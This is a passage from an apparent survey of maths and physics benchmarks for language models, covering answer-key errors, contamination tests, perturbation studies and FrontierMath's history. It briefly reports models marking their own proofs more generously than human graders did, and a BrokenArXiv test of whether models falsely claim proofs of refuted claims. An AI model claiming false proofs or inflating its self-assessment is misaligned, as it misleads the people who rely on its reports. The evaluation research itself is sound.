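*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and did not remove the ones that models could solve. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. In one, the solver has to find a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically, which took one of that paper's authors about a day.

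The organisers turned formulas into numbers before marking, because software often fails to recognise a formula written in another form. Ansari and colleagues found an example in another physics benchmark, where the key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18 and the marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6), an equal quantity.

With web access and the ability to write and run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 questions right, at an average cost of under $3 per question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 got 27 and 21. Each agent had only one run. The Wilson interval for 49 out of 50 extends from about 90% to nearly 100%, so chance could explain Astra's lead over Opus but not its high accuracy.

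At first the organisers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The only problem it failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve and depends on a somewhat playful reading of the prompt. No other model solved it either.

Disagreements like these become more common as models improve, even if the key is written just as carefully. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and that the model's errors are independent of the key's. A model that is right half the time will be right where the key is wrong on 2.5% of questions, and wrong where the key is right on 47.5%, so the key is wrong in about one in twenty of these conflicts. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the figures are 4.9% and 1.9%, so the key is wrong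 in more than 70% of the conflicts and the raw score mostly measures the key's quality.

It then makes sense to recheck a question when the model's answer is marked wrong. But people may recheck only those questions, and an expert who has read the model's argument may be too easily persuaded by it. Chandra and colleagues also found two prompts that didn't specify which conventions to use, and they changed the answer key to accept the agents' choices. Neither step seems unreasonable, but both could only raise scores. A second expert who worked out the answer without seeing the model's would be a better judge.

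### Reasoning or recall

GPQA's web test shows that a clever outsider can't find the answer in half an hour, but the question may still take little reasoning, because a model may remember the answer from specialist literature in its training data. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the questions mainly test very specific knowledge. HLE's check for searchable questions doesn't rule out recall either. HLE-Diamond classes half of its questions as knowledge, so its overall score averages two abilities, and a model could raise it by improving at only one.

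*TheoPhysEval* is more informative because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has published. However, some contributors used AI tools on their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. When they also ran the five agents without web search, the total number of correct answers fell only from 177 out of 250 to 174. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from earlier papers, so the agents must have either memorised a large part of the literature or been able to derive it again. Chandra and colleagues think memorisation is more likely, but the agents would still have had to adapt what they remembered to produce the new answers.

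Weaker models often failed at this step. On the black-hole problem, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Ansari and colleagues saw something similar on an HLE question, where GPT-5.6 Sol took a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity in three of its four attempts. These exams therefore do measure some reasoning, mainly the ability to notice when a known result no longer applies. *PHYRD* (2026) is designed to test this ability separately, with 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 that change the theoretical conditions.

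Success on such questions is weaker evidence of the ability to do research as a whole. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and finding a question worth asking. Ansari and colleagues tested agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of the same kind had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, but the ones tested did not fully solve any of the physics problems.

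## GSM8K: school maths, memorised answers and altered questions

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) consists of problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve, unlike GPQA and HLE, whose questions specialists wrote to be difficult. OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, when language models could match people on many other tasks but often failed at arithmetic problems with several steps. Leading models now solve nearly all of it, and researchers have spent years trying to find out how many of the right answers come from memory.

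### Writing and marking the problems

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI made GSM8K. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organised the rest. The writers could borrow ideas from questions generated by GPT-3, and software compared the problems with one another to discourage writers from reusing templates. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any for which the new answer differed from the original. The collection has 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them.

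In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Most harnesses compare the last number in the model's response with the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The first scores were low. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 20.6% of the test problems after training on the training set, and only 5.2% when it had to answer without writing out the steps. From the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues made what they called a naive estimate that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. As an alternative to a larger model, they used a second model to pick the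 most promising of 100 attempted solutions, which helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K. Much smaller models had also passed 80%, partly by training on problems like those in the test. *TinyGSM* (2023) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2% by training it on imitation GSM8K problems, then past 80% by adding a second model to choose among its answers. Schmon treats such saturation as evidence about which conclusions a score can support, and proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating the assumptions behind their conclusions.

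### Errors in the key

Like MMLU and HLE, GSM8K has some faulty problems. When OpenAI's contractors rechecked a sample of the finished problems, they still disagreed on the answers to 1.7%. If the same rate holds for the test set, about 22 of its 1,319 problems are wrong or ambiguous.

Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove as many wrong answers and ambiguities as they could. They call the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks, including GSM8K-Platinum. The best models still failed some elementary word problems after the corrections, so errors in the answer key do not explain all the points that models lose.

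Removing the faulty problems can change how two models compare. Suppose model A fails 5 of the sound problems, model B fails 20, and both are marked wrong on all 22 faulty ones. On the original test they make 27 and 42 errors, for scores of 98.0% and 96.8%. Once the faulty problems are removed, model B has four times as many errors as model A, which is a large difference to anyone who needs a reliable system. If model B has instead memorised the key's answers to all 22 faulty problems, it makes 20 errors on the original test and ranks ahead of model A, which still makes 27.

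### Looking for memorised problems

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the benchmark. Developers often do this and delete the matches. The search can miss reworded or translated problems, and outsiders usually can't run it at all because they can't see the training data of closed models (Sharma and Chopra, *EsoLang-Bench*, 2026). This also makes it hard to check for contamination in coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified. Finding a match doesn't show that it raised the model's score. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, but later tests on new problems found almost no inflation in its GSM8K score.

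Another method, which needs access only to the model, is to give it the opening of a benchmark problem and check whether it can supply the rest word for word. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and several other collections. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2^24 a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

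The table gives the percentage of problems that two models completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, before the problems in the last two rows were published. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although the missing text usually contained information needed to solve them, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500. A benchmark's age alone doesn't explain the pattern, because MinervaMath dates from 2022 and Qwen could complete almost none of its problems.

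A few exact completions are weak evidence of contamination. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 3, probably because competition problems often end in stock phrases. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

### Training gains that depended on MATH-500

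The contamination of MATH-500 also affected research on how to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025 several groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

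Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised MATH-500 answers.

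The harness also accounts for part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, lowered the scores of models that had not yet learned to use it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template.

The new arithmetic problems, unlike those in MATH-500, require long calculations with awkward decimals and almost no interpretation, so training with random rewards might fail to improve scores on them for reasons other than their novelty. Memorisation is still the most likely explanation, because Qwen could recite so much of MATH-500. Either way, a gain that appears only for Qwen models on old benchmarks is poor evidence that a training method improves mathematical reasoning.

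### GSM1k: the same test with new problems

Researchers can also write new problems that closely match the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets, much as HLE's organisers can with their public and private questions. Scale AI, one of those organisers, had already done this for GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set, GSM1k, which has 1,205 problems and cost about $180,000.

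The comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. Scale's writers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from language models. They produced 2,108 problems. Other workers solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and 1,375 remained after this check and a quality audit. The team then dropped 170 more so that the answers matched GSM8K's in magnitude, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

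Zhang and colleagues also tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. A group of 14 is too small to rule out a modest difference in difficulty, but if GSM1k were clearly harder, all models should have done worse on it, and many didn't.

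The table shows some of the results, as percentages. A positive gap means a lower score on the new problems. The last column comes from a rerun with a prompt whose worked examples were not from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
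| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error of the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores is about 2 points, so many individual models' gaps could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on patterns within model families. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and nearly every Mistral model did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap.

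The size of the gaps is less certain than the pattern because it varied with the prompt. Across the six Phi models, the average gap was 3.8 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the other one. The prompt could also affect scores far more than any memorisation. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, and its gap changed from −3.1 to 6.4 points. The harness marked correct answers in an unexpected format as wrong, which may explain the lower score.

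Even the models with large gaps could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2 solved about half of the new problems, roughly as many as Llama-2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Phi-2's GSM8K score was a few points too high as a measure of its ability, but memorisation did not account for most of the score.

A small gap doesn't show that a strong model's training data was clean, because a model that can already solve nearly all the problems gains almost nothing from memorising answers. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the old problems and can solve a share a of any others, it will score m + (1 − m)a on the old set and a on the new one, so the gap is m(1 − a). For Yi-6B-Chat, a gap of 8 points implies that m is about 12%. If GPT-4o had memorised the same 12%, its gap would be only 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error.

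Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation over the possibility that leading developers filter their data more carefully. Their reason is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Confidence in the exact wording

GSM1k also made it possible to check a cheaper sign of contamination, the one that Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for in GPT-3: how predictable a model finds the text. Zhang and colleagues measured this by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to each token of a GSM8K problem, then dividing by the number of characters so that models with different tokens could be compared:

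(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters and xᵢ is the i-th token. A higher value means the wording was more predictable to the model.

Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.03), and the measure is unreliable for a single model. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest value and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Llemma had high values but almost no gap, and Math-Shepherd had a fairly low value but one of the largest gaps.

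Math-Shepherd's developers used synthetic data to reward good reasoning steps during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this gave the model information about GSM8K solutions without including the problems. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. A test that measures a model's confidence in the benchmark's exact wording will miss these causes. The comparison with new problems can detect their effect but can't show which cause is responsible.

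### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

Writing a thousand new problems is expensive, so a perturbation test alters existing ones in ways that should not change their difficulty. In the Apple paper *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. In one original problem, 62 toys consist of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds conditions that keep the answer a whole number. The team generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on all 5,000.

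They also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding to each problem a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Some of the results, as percentages, are below.

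| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered the average score more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain some of the drop. They also hypothesised, much more broadly, that language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and imitated steps from their training data. That hypothesis doesn't fit the models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations.

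### Were the altered problems equally hard?

The evidence for a drop was also weaker than it appeared. Each model's original score came from only 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 80% to 93%. Its score on the altered problems, 82.1%, falls within that range. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better. Tests on groups of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general drop.

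Two of the four significant results (one of the three apparent declines and the only improvement) look doubtful for another reason. Apple's table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the altered problems, 25.6%, although they had scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share a score, so some of these figures are probably copying errors.

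Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that most of the drops were significant in their own test, which treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. That assumption is reasonable for claims about those problems, but not about school maths in general. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

The altered problems also had larger numbers. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, so it can never be the original 62. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. If other templates were similar, arithmetic errors could explain most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference between the two sets of ranges was less than a point.

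Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the result for each problem, accounting for how the 50 versions of a problem are related to each other and to the original. They found significant changes in eight models, where chance would produce about one. They also confirmed that the numbers in the altered problems were larger overall than those in the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of four other prompts.

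Some small models from 2024 did have trouble with the altered problems, for various reasons. Długosz and colleagues point to weak arithmetic, difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object, and trouble with the required answer format. Only some of these are failures of reasoning, and all of them can occur in a model that hasn't memorised GSM8K.

### Were the added statements irrelevant?

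The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp were far too large to be chance, and ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model. The main objection is that a reader may reasonably assume a detail in a maths problem is there for a purpose, and sometimes the detail does change the answer.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus wrote 945 new ones in the same style. On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the added statements to be irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a statement that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by no more than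 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

The GPT-4o tested was the version current when Apple's paper came out, so its recovery must come from the choice of questions rather than a better model. That choice is open to doubt, because GPT-5.5 may have rejected exactly the statements that tend to mislead language models. A second model agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the statements, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but the drops in score were still indistinguishable from zero. A small effect could remain, because the standard error is about 2 points with 117 questions and a score of 95%.

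Some of the original failures are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. In one Apple question, the model has to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices. The large drops Apple reported probably come from both mistakes like this and ambiguous questions, but outsiders can't work out how much each contributed without the original data.

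## AIME and FrontierMath: new competition problems and private research problems

Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k to get school maths problems that no model could have memorised. Competitions publish harder problems every year at no cost to the people testing models, and a model that finished training before a competition can't have learned its answers. Epoch AI guarded against contamination in another way, by commissioning problems for FrontierMath and keeping them private. Neither approach protects against mistakes in the problems, which turned out to be FrontierMath's biggest weakness.

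### Thirty problems a year

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high-school students. The 2025 edition came in two versions, AIME I and AIME II, with 15 problems each. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, combines them into a 30-problem test. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match, and a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

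*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tests leading models within hours or days of a new competition. The researchers also looked for contamination in AIME 2024, whose problems had been online for a year. Because one year's problems may be harder than another's, they used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model's 2024 and 2025 scores should match roughly the same human percentile. Many models scored higher than this on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller for the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

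New competition problems may already exist online in a similar form. Balunovic and colleagues found this for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though most were easy ones that didn't affect the overall results. Problems also stop being new once models are trained on more recent data. *USA* still used AIME 2025 in September 2026, when the problems were new only to models with older training data.

Thirty problems also leave a lot to chance. MathArena gives each model four attempts at every problem and averages the results, which reduces the luck of a single run but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. Let pᵢ be a model's chance of solving problem i. If the n problems are a random draw from a larger pool and the model attempts each one k times, the variance of its average score is

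[Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/k]/n

where E is the average over the pool. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. Balunovic and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals as if all the answers were independent, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points for a model that scores 90% on 30 problems. If the model solves the same 27 problems every time, the standard error is 5.5 points, exactly as it would be with one attempt.

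Bean and colleagues pointed out that success on AIME's calculator-free problems may not carry over to problems with larger numbers. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues more broadly that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar ones, and that the difficulty lies in finishing the calculation in the 12 minutes available. Its author, who has helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers, found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones.

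### Answers and proofs

A solver can reach the right number without knowing why it is right. To find the number of ways to tile a strip of length 40, for example, a solver can count the ways for a few short strips, spot a pattern and extend it. A program that checks only the number will give full marks, even though a human grader would want a proof that the pattern continues.

In 2025 models were far better at finding answers than at writing proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested them on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for which AIME is a qualifier. Experts wrote a marking scheme that rewarded partial progress, and two of them marked each anonymised solution. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. Some models boxed a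 whole proof as if it were a final answer, or treated every problem as if it had a numerical answer.

Later that year, GPT-5 averaged 91% on four final-answer contests but got only 38% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), three points short of a bronze medal. The IMO requires proofs, but it is also a harder contest, so the need for proofs doesn't explain the whole difference. But the 38% was generous, because GPT-5 wrote 32 proofs for each problem and submitted the one it judged best. A grader who read some of the raw attempts estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that other systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the same Olympiad.

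By 2026 the gap had almost closed. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on that year's USAMO. A DeepSeek model with additional proof-checking software scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The contest's official jury marked the solutions, and the score would have placed the model among the top three human participants.

Proofs take much longer to mark than numerical answers, and the choice of marker can change the result. Human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs on the 2026 USAMO 47.0%. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, but Opus gave its own proofs 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. A panel of all three models, which used the lowest mark after discussing any large disagreement, gave them 46.4%.

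Final answers can also be hard to grade automatically when they are complicated formulas. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) found that when two automatic judges disagreed about answers to sound questions, one of them, Omni-Judge, was wrong 96.4% of the time. MathArena now uses a language model to compare each answer with the key. Dekoninck and colleagues found that this model judged 99.65% of past responses correctly, so the problem seems solvable with a good enough judge.

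### MathArena moves to research papers

GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT in 2026, and MathArena retired them. MathArena's newer benchmarks use results from recent research papers. For ArXivMath, a language model extracts a question with a single final answer from a paper, and a person checks the question. The organisers make a new edition every month and retire it after three months. An edition takes about $100 of model use and a day of a reviewer's time, far less than GSM1k required. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October 2026 edition.

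BrokenArXiv tests whether models are honest about proofs by asking them to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. A response gets full points for identifying the claim as false, two-thirds for admitting failure, and none for claiming a proof. In 168 responses on the August edition, GPT-6 Astra identified the claim as false 77 times, admitted failure 91 times, and never claimed a proof. A model that reliably avoids claiming false proofs saves mathematicians a lot of checking, but final-answer scores don't measure this.

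ArXivLean asks models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 47.2% on 53 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35.8%. The scores are low partly because models must translate the mathematics into Lean, even though the reviewers keep only theorems whose proofs are practical to write in it.

### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, with problems by more than 70 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 originally had 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. It published twelve of these 350 problems as samples and kept the rest private.

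According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote for Tier 4, a problem had to be one that a professional mathematician would work on or give to a very gifted graduate student. Its answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. A model is unlikely to guess such a number, so a correct answer is good evidence that it worked through most of the problem, though it could still have relied on a pattern that it hadn't proved.

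According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code, and it submits a short program that must produce the answer within 30 seconds. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. The limit is a million tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message.

Some of the best scores over time are below.

| Date | System | Problems | Score |
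|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Best models at launch | Original set | Under 2% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | 29% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Tier 4 | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 98% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system ran without the usual token limit, although Epoch entered the problems itself and Google's developers never saw them. The 98% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and corresponds to about one miss on the 41 private Tier 4 problems left after the correction. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported on 22 September that Astra had solved the last problem as well. Epoch had thought some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades.

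### Errors in two-fifths of the problems

When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The version released in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. This is a much higher rate than in MMLU or the public part of Humanity's Last Exam, even though experts had written and vetted every problem. Keeping the problems private may have made the error rate worse, because outsiders couldn't check them for mistakes.

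The errors affect how earlier results should be interpreted. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. It solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once. All the models Epoch had tested solved 57% between them, leaving 125 unsolved. The researcher gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at ten of these, and it failed every time.

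Epoch guessed that further attempts with the same models would never solve more than 70% of the problems, and attributed about 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors in the problems. The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or about 43%, which is also the share that no model had solved. The flawed problems and the unsolved ones are not necessarily the same, because a model can solve a problem despite a minor error and can fail a sound one. But faulty problems probably explain some of the apparent limit on the models' performance.

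Models' correct answers were sometimes marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly solved a public problem as written, but their answer didn't match the key because the problem was worded incorrectly. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had also lost a point on Tier 4 because of a grading error.

Limits in the harness also held scores down. Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. In MathArena's tests on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, Dekoninck and colleagues originally allowed 20 uses of the code tool per problem. When they raised this to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score went from 25% to 50%.

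### OpenAI's funding and access

After OpenAI reported a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model, it emerged that the company had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all of its private problems and solutions (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). Epoch had held back only 50 problems for independent testing. Epoch and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on the problems, and pointed to the held-out set as the safeguard.

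OpenAI had announced two scores for each of o3 and the smaller o3-mini, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. In a comment under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch says that it measured 11% for o3-mini and that the public couldn't get the higher performance from the model. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing time, or that the scores differed because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used 290. The gap therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

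The agreement not to train on the problems would not by itself stop a developer from testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the best one. The held-out set could reveal only a large effect on scores. For a model that scores about 25%, the standard error on the 50 held-out problems is 6 points, so its scores on those and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

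Later results suggest that access does not explain most of OpenAI's success. Google's system set the Tier 4 record in May 2026 without such access. OpenAI's models also lead on ArXivMath, whose questions come from papers that appeared only weeks earlier. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between Tier 4 and ArXivMath scores across 28 models. One company could still have a modest advantage despite a correlation that high, and these results do not establish how much access helped o3.

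### Unsolved problems as test items

In early 2026 Epoch AI released the first version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so there was no answer key to leak. According to Epoch's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board judges whether they are interesting enough, and a computer has to be able to check any solution.

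One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A program can check a proposed grid almost instantly, but finding one is very hard. In August 2026 a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found a solution.

Epoch owns this benchmark and sells access to the checking programs. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, but its access is less worrying than before, because a checking program contains no solution. A developer could train a model to satisfy the program, but if the program is sound, any success would be a real mathematical result.

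The disadvantage is that the score has no fixed scale. The collection had only 50 problems in August 2026, when AI had solved three of them, mostly less interesting ones, according to Understanding AI. Epoch AI has also had to keep changing the list. It removed one problem that already had an AI-generated solution, because no solution would have been worth publishing. It removed two others because the programs couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution, and another because a counterexample small enough to check might not exist. A score of 100% may be impossible. Solved problems are also of little use for testing later models, which may have been trained on the solutions.

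It can also be unclear whether a human or an AI solved a problem. Epoch initially counted a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, because the mathematicians involved couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" category for such cases.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier in work the site had not listed. A model might reproduce such a solution from its training data and appear to have made a discovery.

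Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a stricter test. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3% (95% Wilson interval about 1% to 10%), and the other four models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000.

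The Lean requirement probably lowers these scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that the written version could cite.

### The proofs of 2026

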